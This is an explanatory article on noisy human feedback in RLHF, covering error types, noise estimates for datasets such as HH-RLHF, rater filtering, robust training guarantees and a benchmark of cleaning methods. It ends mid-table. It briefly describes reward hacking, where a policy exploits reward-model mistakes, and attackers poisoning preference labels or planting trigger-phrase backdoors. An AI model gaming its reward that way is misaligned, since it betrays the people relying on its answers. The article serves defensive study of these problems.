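# Cleaning and combining noisy human feedback: filtering, outlier suppression and ensembles, and what they cannot correct

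## How human comparisons train a model, and the ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining on web text teaches a model to continue a passage plausibly, but it does not favour answers that are helpful, true or safe. Those qualities are easier to recognise than to put into a formula, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for finetuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

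According to *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have reported significant noise in their preference data. To reduce its effect, engineers can drop unreliable raters, delete or reverse suspect labels, train with an objective that gives less weight to labels that look wrong, pool several raters' views, or average several models of what raters like. Each remedy assumes something about how the errors arise, and "noise" covers errors with very different causes.

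### From a choice to a trained policy

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three steps. First, a rater (a hired worker or an ordinary user) reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The result is called a comparison, or preference pair. Second, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. Third, they train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

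The usual link between a choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the logistic function σ of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

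loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A wrong label on a clear case moves the reward model far more than a right one. When the chosen answer already scores 3 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If the label is reversed, the loss is about 3.05, and the gradient on the gap between the two scores is about twenty times as large.

In the third step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. No human needs to see these answers, so a mistake in the reward model affects training directly. The policy may score higher by exploiting such mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

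Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy. Putting that score into the loss above trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning step. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, attribute the recent move towards such losses to the computational cost of RLHF. Bad labels still affect DPO, because a reversed comparison trains the policy directly.

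### When errors average out

Public datasets often have just one rater for each comparison, so a majority vote on a single pair is rarely possible. Instead, the reward model averages the raters' judgments, because it has to fit thousands of similar comparisons with the same parameters.

Suppose that on some type of pair a share q of the labels favours answer A. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) = q, so the reward model settles on a gap of ln(q / (1 − q)). Now let p be the share that would favour A if nobody erred, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one. If errors hit both answers alike, then

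q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

A flip rate below one half weakens the learned preference but doesn't reverse it. If every careful rater would pick A, then with a flip rate of 10%, A still scores ln 9, or about 2.2, higher. Above one half, the preference reverses, and collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

The harm from flipped labels depends on the flip rate for each type of pair, rather than the rate across the whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the expected training loss on an input x into (1 − ρ(x)) times the loss against the true label plus ρ(x) times the loss against wrong ones, where ρ(x) is the probability of a labeling error on x. When ρ(x) is high, wrong labels dominate training on x, even if the rest of the dataset is clean.

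### Five things called noise

The simplest errors are slips, as when a rater misreads a prompt, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention near the end of a shift. Casper and colleagues point out that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Slips that are unrelated to the content of the answers are random errors, and they average out. When researchers add artificial noise to preference data, they usually simulate slips. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for wrong labels, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair independently, with a fixed probability of 5 to 30%. Success in such a test is evidence that a method can handle slips, but only weak evidence that it can handle other kinds of error.

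During the data curation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), even trained annotators struggled with pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context. Difficulty alone can raise the flip rate to at most 50%, because a rater who cannot tell which answer is better guesses at random. These errors average out, but slowly. To be equally sure which answer is better takes roughly forty times as many labels at a flip rate of 40% as at 10%. Averaging is less reliable when raters who cannot judge the substance rely on some visible cue, because they then tend to err in the same direction.

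Hostile labels come from raters who want to damage the model. If 2% of raters reverse every label they give, a flip rate of 10% rises to 11.6%, which is hard to notice. Casper and colleagues describe a more targeted attack, in which a rater plants a backdoor by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. Other raters probably won't see prompts with that phrase, so there will be no honest labels to outvote the false ones. In 2023, they were unsure how practical such attacks were.

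A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of answer. For example, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that an answer's assertiveness skews how many factual errors raters perceive in it. If the bias pushes the flip rate on such answers past one half, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong ones. Hiring more raters does not help, because the new raters have the same bias.

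Real differences in what people want are not errors, although they look the same in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity and gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. The standard model of feedback, which Casper and colleagues describe and criticise, assumes one human with one reward function, plus random noise, so a minority taste can only enter as noise. If 60% of raters like detail, averaging gives the detailed answer a reward lead of about 0.4 but loses information about the raters' different preferences. The policy then tends to write at length for everyone, including the other 40%.

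Telling disagreement from error takes more than one opinion about the same answer. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two judges per answer, which many open datasets lack. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some recorded choices may express no settled preference.

### How much of the common data is mislabelled

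Measuring an error rate requires correct labels to compare with, and preference data don't include them. Yeh and Li define a noisy dataset as a mixture in which an unobserved share α of the comparisons comes from a source where the label is unreliable or the prompt or answers are poor, and the rest comes from a reliable source. In published estimates, researchers use some judge in place of the correct labels and count how often the dataset's labels disagree with it.

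Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the labels (125,334 of 321,600 samples) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, as looking wrong. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares each label with a classifier's predictions. The figure calls for caution, partly because their description of the procedure does not name the classifier. It also may not measure how many comparisons are wrong. Their reward models work on single answers with a high or low rating, and if the flags follow the same set-up, they apply to those ratings. The better of two poor answers would then have a high rating, which could reasonably be flagged even though the rater chose correctly between the two.

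Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the same dataset against eight high-ranking public reward models. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of the comparisons, and only one to three agreed with it on a further 18.7%. A majority of the models therefore disagreed with the label in about 26% of cases, with a higher rate for comparisons about harmlessness (39%) than for those about helpfulness (21%). All eight agreed with the human on only 37% of the dataset. The estimated error rate thus depends on how many models must disagree before a label counts as wrong, ranging from 7% if all eight must disagree to 63% if one is enough.

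New human labels give the committee's judgments some support. When three people relabelled 160 of the pairs, they chose the original answer more often when more reward models had agreed with it. But the committee isn't independent of the original labels. At least five of its eight models had HH-RLHF in their training data, so they had partly learned the labels they were used to check, along with any systematic bias in them. The count of conflicts is therefore probably too low.

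Wang and colleagues go further and check a dataset using reward models trained on that same dataset. They treat a comparison as suspect when these models score the rejected answer above the chosen one, which Yeh and Li report happened in a significant proportion of the data. Because the models learn the general pattern of the labels, this method can find labels that depart from the pattern but cannot detect when the pattern itself is wrong.

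| Dataset | Who or what gave the labels | Judge used as reference | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Majority of eight reward models | 25.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | All eight reward models | 7.1% |
| SHP | People | Cleanlab | 47.8% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | Cleanlab | 1.4% |

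Low noise estimates need as much care as high ones, because a classifier trained on the labels flags little wherever they are predictable, even if they are consistently biased. If every rater always preferred the longer answer, the classifier would learn that rule and the estimated noise would be close to zero. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth in their experiments because the estimates for these datasets are low.

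Some tasks outside language have a known correct answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences in two simulated control datasets with the reward function programmed into the task, and finds that they conflict in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats this as exceptionally heavy noise. But random error can hardly be the whole explanation, because choosing at random would produce conflicts only half the time. Either the raters shared a mistaken impression of what they saw, or they were judging something the reward function does not measure.

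Labels can also be checked against the same judgements collected in a different format. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), about 60% of the feedback could yield contradictory preferences depending on whether it was collected as ratings or rankings. Each of these percentages depends on both the dataset and the judge, so figures that rest on different judges cannot show which dataset is cleaner.

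### A worked example with 10,000 comparisons

A hypothetical example shows why the overall error rate is a poor guide. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one, and each pair is labelled by a single rater. In 8,000 ordinary pairs, raters err at random 10% of the time. In the other 2,000, the wrong answer sounds confident and the right one hesitant, and raters choose the wrong one 70% of the time.

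| Type of pair | Comparisons | Wrong labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| Confident wrong answer against hesitant right one | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22% |

If the 22% error rate were the same for every type of pair, a reward model with enough data would put the right answer ahead by ln(78/22), about 1.3, on all of them. The noise would only reduce precision. Because the errors are uneven, a reward model that can tell the two types apart learns to put the right answer ahead by 2.2 in ordinary pairs and the wrong answer ahead by about 0.85 in the others. It therefore prefers the right answer in 8,000 cases and the wrong one in 2,000. Ten times as much data from the same raters would give the same result, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to sound sure.

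Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with the raters on comparisons held back from training. This test does not catch the bias. On fresh labels with the same pattern of errors, the model that has absorbed the bias agrees in 7,200 ordinary cases and 1,400 of the others, or 86% of the time. A reward model that always preferred the right answer would score lower, agreeing in 7,200 and 600, or 78% of the time.

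## Filtering out malicious and careless raters

A developer can filter out bad feedback before training starts by leaving out certain labels or ignoring certain people. The need is greatest when the raters are members of the public. In 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States and planned to keep improving it with data from those conversations. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) expected that some users would not care enough to give adequate feedback and that others would be hostile. A companion paper from the same group tested ways to filter such users out.

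### Judging the label or judging the person

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call honest users helpers and the rest trolls. Each user sends messages and labels each one safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learns from the labels. This task is simpler than comparing two answers, but both are two-way choices, so the same filters could work on preference data, with a reward model in place of the classifier.

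An example-level filter judges each label on its own:

1. Split the training data into k parts, and for each part train a model on all the others.
2. Let each model predict the labels in the part it did not see. Wherever the prediction and the user's label disagree, remove the example or reverse its label.
3. Train a model on the corrected data and use it to correct the validation set in the same way.
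4. Train the final classifier on the corrected data.

The models have to predict labels they were not trained on, because a model can memorise a wrong label and then agree with it.

A user-level filter also considers the same person's other feedback. The simplest version, per-user removal, measures how often each user disagrees with the same predictions and removes all of a user's data if that rate exceeds a threshold. This is crude because it discards a part-time troll's correct labels and keeps an honest user's mistakes. A combined method therefore removes the worst users first and then removes individual suspect labels from everyone else.

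The third version, which Ju and colleagues call soft per-user robust removal, never rejects a person outright. It gives each example x the score

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g,

where f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. Examples below a threshold go. Suppose that α and the threshold are both 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the label goes.

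### Error rates when half the users are trolls

To test the filters, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark from 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and in most of them simulated trolls made up half the users. The standard troll reversed 80% of its labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. A lazy troll gave a random label 80% of the time, so about 20% were wrong. The hardest type to filter sent only unsafe messages whose harm was difficult to recognise, and marked them all as safe.

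The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. The last row shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

| Method | Helpers only | Half reverse labels | Half lazy | Half mark subtle harm as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Example-level removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
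| Per-user and example-level removal | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft per-user removal | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Removal of all troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues reduced errors by combining evidence about users with evidence about single examples, which cut the error rate from 31% to 12% against standard trolls. They conclude that user-level methods work best, but their figures support a narrower claim, because removing whole users did worse than removing single examples against both the standard and the lazy trolls. When everyone was honest, the combined filter raised the error rate by at most two percentage points. However, it discarded a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

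All of these filters use models trained on the same labels they check, so they work only where fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The experiment with the last troll type did not meet that condition. No helper in it sent a subtle unsafe message, so every label on such messages was wrong. All four filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that the lack of correctly labelled examples and the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels are part of the reason.

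### From BlenderBot 3 to present practice

Ju and colleagues also tested removal methods on data from the BlenderBot 3 deployment, which included real trolls. In a sample of users' messages, crowdworkers judged 31% to be of poor quality and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. Soft per-user removal identified bad messages more accurately than example-level removal, because users who behave badly tend to do so repeatedly.

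This is weaker support for filtering feedback than it may seem, because the BlenderBot users in the test had written messages but had not labelled anything. The filter therefore used an existing safety classifier's score instead of checking labels. The test showed that a person's other messages help to identify an abusive one, but not whether their other comparisons help to identify a dishonest one.

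Those methods are four years old, but crowdsourcing platforms still score people as well as labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-to-image models, reports that these platforms check labellers against questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each labeller. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site used commercial tools to block bots and looked for anomalies by comparing the distribution of each user's votes with past distributions.

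The Arena identified users by IP address, which is unreliable because everyone in an office may share one address and one person may use several. A user-level filter also needs a fair number of labels from each person to be reliable. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends limiting how many votes an account can cast in a given time, so that a hostile user needs more accounts to have the same effect. However, a low limit also blocks some votes from the most active honest users.

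These defences leave gaps. Researchers have got past the Arena's bot detection, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes changing a model's behaviour with the kind of feedback any ordinary user can give.

### Screens for careless raters

Careless raters are easier to catch than malicious ones because they aren't trying to hide. The most direct way to screen for them is to ask a question with a known answer. When Ju and colleagues hired crowdworkers to judge the BlenderBot messages, they used five conversations as an entry test, then mixed one conversation with a known answer into the real work. They discarded every judgement from workers who got that conversation wrong.

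This works better with more questions. Suppose a careful rater errs on 10% of them and a careless one picks at random. With five questions and one error allowed, 92% of careful raters and 19% of careless ones pass. With twenty questions and five errors allowed, 99% of careful raters and 2% of careless ones pass, but each rater spends time on twenty comparisons that add nothing to the dataset.

Known-answer questions also need answers that are beyond dispute, which usually makes them easier than the real work. A rater who spots an obvious arithmetic slip may be unable to judge a long medical answer. If the people who wrote the answer key share the raters' biases, the test scores biased answers as correct. A hostile rater who misbehaves only on certain topics can still get a perfect score.

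An attention check is an instruction hidden in the task, such as a line in the middle of an answer that tells the rater to choose the left-hand option. It is easy to add and catches raters who do not read the text. But it does not test judgement, since someone can read every word and then choose by length or tone. A rater who hands the work to a chatbot may well pass too.

Response times can help identify careless raters without adding questions to the task. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes almost two and a half minutes, so a choice made after ten seconds cannot rest on a full reading. Setting a minimum time catches raters who click through the task, but misses those who leave the page open while doing something else. It also penalises honest raters when a quick choice is justified, for instance when one answer is in the wrong language.

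A developer can test whether raters are consistent by showing them the same pair again later, with the two answers in the opposite order. If a rater errs at random with probability ε each time, the two choices match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 82% for an error rate of 10% and 50% for someone who guesses. The choices never match for a rater who always clicks on the left, but they match every time for a rater who always prefers the longer answer or a troll who reverses every label. Honest raters also change their minds about close calls, so a strict cut-off removes some of them for being unsure.

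None of these screens can find a shared bias, because the raters who have it may be attentive, unhurried and consistent.

### Guarantees when the corruption is limited

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be proved about hostile feedback when an attacker controls only a limited share of it. The attacker can inspect a dataset of N comparisons and change up to a fraction ε of them in any way, including both the answers and the labels. The learner knows ε but not which comparisons were changed.

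Their method first learns a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. Instead of fitting all the recorded choices, it looks for reward-model parameters θ and a subset S of the comparisons that together maximise

the sum over n in S of log P(choice n | θ), where S contains (1 − ε)N comparisons.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between selecting the (1 − ε)N comparisons that are most probable under the current reward model and refitting the model to them. It stops when refitting brings almost no improvement. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, the method then considers a set of plausible reward models and chooses a policy that does well even under the unfavourable ones.

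The guarantee limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit depends on coverage, which is how well the comparisons span the possible differences between answers. If coverage is good in every direction, the limit grows almost in proportion to the corruption level ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Cutting the corruption from 4% to 1% reduces the limit to about a quarter, a half or 70% of its former value, respectively. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reaches the square-root rate for several interacting agents.

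These results hold only if rewards are a linear function of known features and the dataset is large. The limits also grow quickly with the number of features d. In the square-root case, the limit contains the factor d^(3/2). For a single-step task with 1% corruption and 4,096 features, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation, the limit is about 26,000 even with every unknown constant set to 1. Rewards in that setting cannot exceed 64, so the limit rules nothing out. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

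A second kind of guarantee assumes a limit on the number of corrupted answers per item rather than on the overall fraction. In Yang, Lyu and colleagues' *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, the learner collects feedback during training, asking for the same comparison m times and using the average. The attacker can change at most C of the m answers. The defence raises the average by C/(C + m) of its distance from 1, so that the learner still tries options that the attacker has marked down. The learner finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability if m is large enough for the given C, but no algorithm can help if C has no limit.

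In their grid-world test, the agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, both with and without an attack. But the settings they list imply about eight trillion comparisons for each item, of which the attacker could change fewer than one in a million. So little corruption would hardly matter even without a defence. The approach is also of little use for the many public datasets with one label per comparison, because a single corrupted answer is then the whole sample.

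*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) comes closer to current practice. It studies DPO when an attacker has reversed at most K labels, without trying to identify which ones. For the simplified policies it analyzes, reversing a label changes that comparison's gradient by a fixed amount, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can therefore calculate in advance which K comparisons would do the most harm if reversed, and remove them or give them less weight.

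The resulting bound covers every possible choice of K labels, but it has a drawback even when there is no attack. The comparisons that could do the most harm also have the most influence on training, so removing them shifts the policy away from what training on clean data would have produced. The developer also has to guess K. Yang, Xu and Lai tested the method on three standard preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and found that outright removal helps most when the reversed labels are concentrated among the high-impact pairs.

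All three analyses protect a fixed dataset or a fixed budget. An attacker who can watch training and adapt is harder to contain. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the damage from such an attacker when each new data point has a fixed chance of being corrupt, but so far only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also deals with feedback that arrives during training, and limits the influence of comparisons the learner is uncertain about.

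### Honest minorities and undetected attackers

Filters that look for unusual voting assume that honest people vote alike. The 2025 paper on voting-based leaderboards makes this assumption explicit. Its anomaly detector is based on the intuition that benign users have similar preferences and malicious users deviate from them. This is often reasonable for questions of fact, but for questions of taste it can flag honest raters whose preferences are in the minority.

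In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, 900 like detailed answers, 80 prefer short ones, and 20 are hostile and reverse every choice the majority would make. Half of the comparisons depend on length and half on correctness, and every rater makes a mistake 10% of the time. A model trained on the pool predicts the majority's choices. The typical rater disagrees with the model on 10% of comparisons, a rater who prefers short answers on 50%, and a hostile rater on 90%. A filter that removes everyone above 40% removes the 20 hostile raters, but also the 80 honest raters who prefer short answers.

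Filtering also changes what the reward model learns. Before filtering, 82% of the choices about length favour the detailed answer, so the reward model scores it about 1.5 higher. After filtering, the share rises to 90% and the gap to 2.2. The data look cleaner, but the policy has a stronger incentive to give everyone long answers.

A disagreement threshold of 60% would spare the minority and still catch anyone who reverses every choice. But a hostile rater who reverses only the choices about length would disagree on 50% of comparisons and give the same labels as honest people who prefer short answers, so no analysis of the labels can separate them. Although known-answer questions about correctness would not catch this attacker either, they are fairer to the minority because people with unusual tastes can pass them.

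The available detection figures suggest that statistical filters would miss most of a careful attacker's corrupted data. Duan and colleagues tried six detectors on deliberately corrupted preference pairs. Two of them flagged pairs that received unusual scores from a reward model trained on clean data, much as an example-level filter does. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean pairs, these two caught at most 8.6% of the corrupted pairs, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. The best of the other four, which looked for unusual images, caught 23.8%, perhaps partly because different image generators had produced the clean and corrupted sets.

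In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 corrupted ones, the better reward-based detector would flag about 17 of the 200 and 490 clean pairs. Deleting every flagged pair would remove almost thirty good comparisons for each bad one and leave more than 90% of the corrupted pairs in place. Fresh human labels did not help much either, since the majority of three new annotators confirmed the recorded choice in 92% of the corrupted pairs. The researchers had designed these image pairs to escape notice, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the same detectors would find careless mistakes in text.

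## Removing or relabelling suspect comparisons

A developer who does not know which rater gave which label can still examine the comparisons one at a time. The first step is to find the comparisons whose labels look wrong, and the second is to decide what to do with them, usually deleting them or reversing the labels. A good detector with the wrong treatment can leave a dataset worse than before. Yeh and Li therefore tested the two steps together in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods by training a language model on the data each one produces.

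### Finding the suspects

The simplest detector is an AI judge. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o reads a prompt and both answers, then scores each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. A label is suspect if the rejected answer scores higher. Yeh and Li put the two answers in random order because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. Checking the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF this way costs about $350.

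A second detector, the reward gap, needs no outside judge. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For each comparison they then calculated

mean gap = average over the ten models of [r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)].

The mean gap was negative for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training set, even though the models had trained on those same labels. One comparison about studying for a test had a gap of −5.86, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3%.

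To check this measure, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. They also sorted the training data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths predicted the validation labels worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because comparisons that contradict the general pattern of the labels will train a model that predicts the pattern badly, whether they are mistakes or not.

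Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, drop comparisons where the gap is small, whether positive or negative. They aim to remove close calls rather than wrong labels, so their filter keeps a comparison with a gap of −5. In a sample of 512 comparisons from HH-RLHF, GPT-4's choices matched fewer than half of the labels in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 83% in the fifth with the largest.

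Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their filter. Training on a single label per pair gives a different loss from training on many. For a pair with gap g, the squared difference between the losses is (1 − p)² g², where p is the probability of the recorded choice. They conclude that large gaps reduce this difference because p approaches 1, but g² also grows. If p = σ(g), the squared difference is zero for a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and falls only beyond that. The formula is therefore no reason to drop the closest pairs, and the GPT-4 check is the better argument for doing so.

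A third detector is a committee of outside reward models, like the eight that Yeh and colleagues used to check HH-RLHF. Yeh and Li chose six high-scoring public models from RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Their strict rule flags a comparison only when all six disagree with its label, and a looser rule requires at least four. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses three language models to check a few hundred comparisons and changes a label only if all three mark it wrong. The checked comparisons then serve as clean reference data.

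The remaining methods in PrefCleanBench use heuristics that do not ask which answer is better. Two of them use a program that attaches descriptive tags to each prompt. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, on the theory that they are more complex, and the other keeps 6,000 prompts whose tags cover as many subjects as possible. Three more methods rely on a ratio called instruction-following difficulty:

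difficulty = perplexity(answer given the prompt) / perplexity(answer alone).

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The ratio used here is the answer's perplexity with the prompt divided by its perplexity without it. A ratio above 1 means the prompt does not help to predict the answer, so the two may be largely unrelated. A very low ratio means the task is already easy for the model. One method removes chosen answers whose ratios are at either extreme. The other two compare the ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and remove or reverse the comparisons with the smallest difference.

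### The PrefCleanBench results

Yeh and Li used four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each version of a dataset, original or cleaned, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to imitate the chosen answers, and then trained it with DPO on the comparisons.

A reward model from outside the committee scored the resulting answers. On 200 test prompts, GPT-4o also compared them with answers from the model trained on the original data. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the win-tie rate, which is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o scored the cleaned-data model's answer at least as high as the other model's.

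| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| AI judge, removal | 6.113 (0.490) | 4.189 (0.675) | 6.928 (0.730) | 5.657 (0.470) |
| AI judge, reversal | 5.766 (0.570) | 3.991 (0.585) | 5.745 (0.625) | 5.300 (0.515) |
| Reward gap, removal | 6.333 (0.680) | 3.889 (0.680) | 6.482 (0.665) | 6.534 (0.635) |
| Reward gap, reversal | 5.248 (0.520) | 4.114 (0.690) | 6.125 (0.645) | 5.207 (0.465) |
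| Unanimous vote, removal | 6.278 (0.615) | 4.050 (0.630) | 3.273 (0.525) | 5.211 (0.520) |
| Unanimous vote, reversal | 6.842 (0.625) | 4.020 (0.630) | 3.201 (0.555) | 5.371 (0.420) |
| Majority vote, removal | 7.287 (0.705) | 4.253 (0.650) | 8.478 (0.770) | 6.834 (0.750) |
| Majority vote, reversal | 7.010 (0.695) | 4.028 (0.635) | 3.179 (0.550) | 5.458 (0.495) |
| Most complex prompts | 6.720 (0.760) | 4.001 (0.635) | 7.034 (0.780) | 6.518 (0.550) |
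| Most diverse prompts | 6.770 (0.695) | 3.905 (0.635) | 7.174 (0.710) | 6.682 (0.625) |
| Difficulty, removal | 3.972 (0.385) | 3.843 (0.580) | 6.244 (0.675) | 5.826 (0.530) |
| Difficulty difference, removal | 5.817 (0.730) | 3.992 (0.690) | 7.105 (0.770) | 6.750 (0.650) |
| Difficulty difference, reversal | 5.327 (0.565) | 4.065 (0.650) | 5.228 (0.660) | 5.496 (0.475) |

Majority-vote removal gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, raising it from 6.001 to 7.287 on HH-RLHF and from 6.318 to 8.478 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It was the only method that improved on the original data every time. Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, so a method picked at random was more likely to lower the reward than raise it.

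Removing suspect comparisons gave a higher average reward than reversing their labels in 16 of the 20 cases where the benchmark tried both on the same kind of suspect. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where reversing the labels that the majority rejected cut the average reward to 3.179.

The share of data removed also matters. Yeh and Li used the reward gap to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, and concluded that the best share lies between 20% and 30%. On UltraFeedback, however, every share lowered the average reward, which fell steadily from 3.992 at 10% to 3.731 at 40%, possibly because few labels in this dataset depart from the general pattern. Pan and colleagues estimated that 6% do, so even removing 10% would have deleted some comparisons that fit the pattern.

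Yeh and Li attribute the committee's success to the variety of its members. They examined comparisons on which the committee and the AI judge disagreed, and found that the two answers were usually of similar quality. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the comparison about half the time, whereas a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But if six models vote at random, at least four vote against the recorded choice only 34% of the time, so the committee would usually keep the comparison. It would remove more of these comparisons than a single judge only if its votes leaned against the recorded choice, or if the judge often gave both answers the same score.

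### Why removal usually beats reversal

Reversing a label helps only if the other answer really is better. Yeh and colleagues studied how often this is true when three annotators relabelled their sample of 160 HH-RLHF comparisons. The annotators could also answer that both answers were good or both bad, and they wrote down their reasons. From these notes, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability:

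- Plain mislabelling. A user asks what else to do on a date besides board games, and the rater chooses the answer that suggests board games.
- Subjective questions. Whether a shopping district or a zoo is the better suggestion for a visitor to San Diego depends on the visitor.
- Different criteria. One answer recommends a product at once and the other first asks about the user's budget, so raters who value speed and raters who value precision choose differently.
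- Different thresholds. Two answers are barely helpful, and some raters see a slight advantage where others find both useless.
- Harmful suggestions in both answers, as when both help a user to plan a burglary.
- False or irrelevant content in both answers.

The next table shows how often each source accounted for three kinds of problem: labels that all eight reward models and most annotators rejected, pairs in which most annotators found both answers bad, and pairs on which annotators disagreed with each other.

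| Source of unreliability | Label rejected by models and annotators | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
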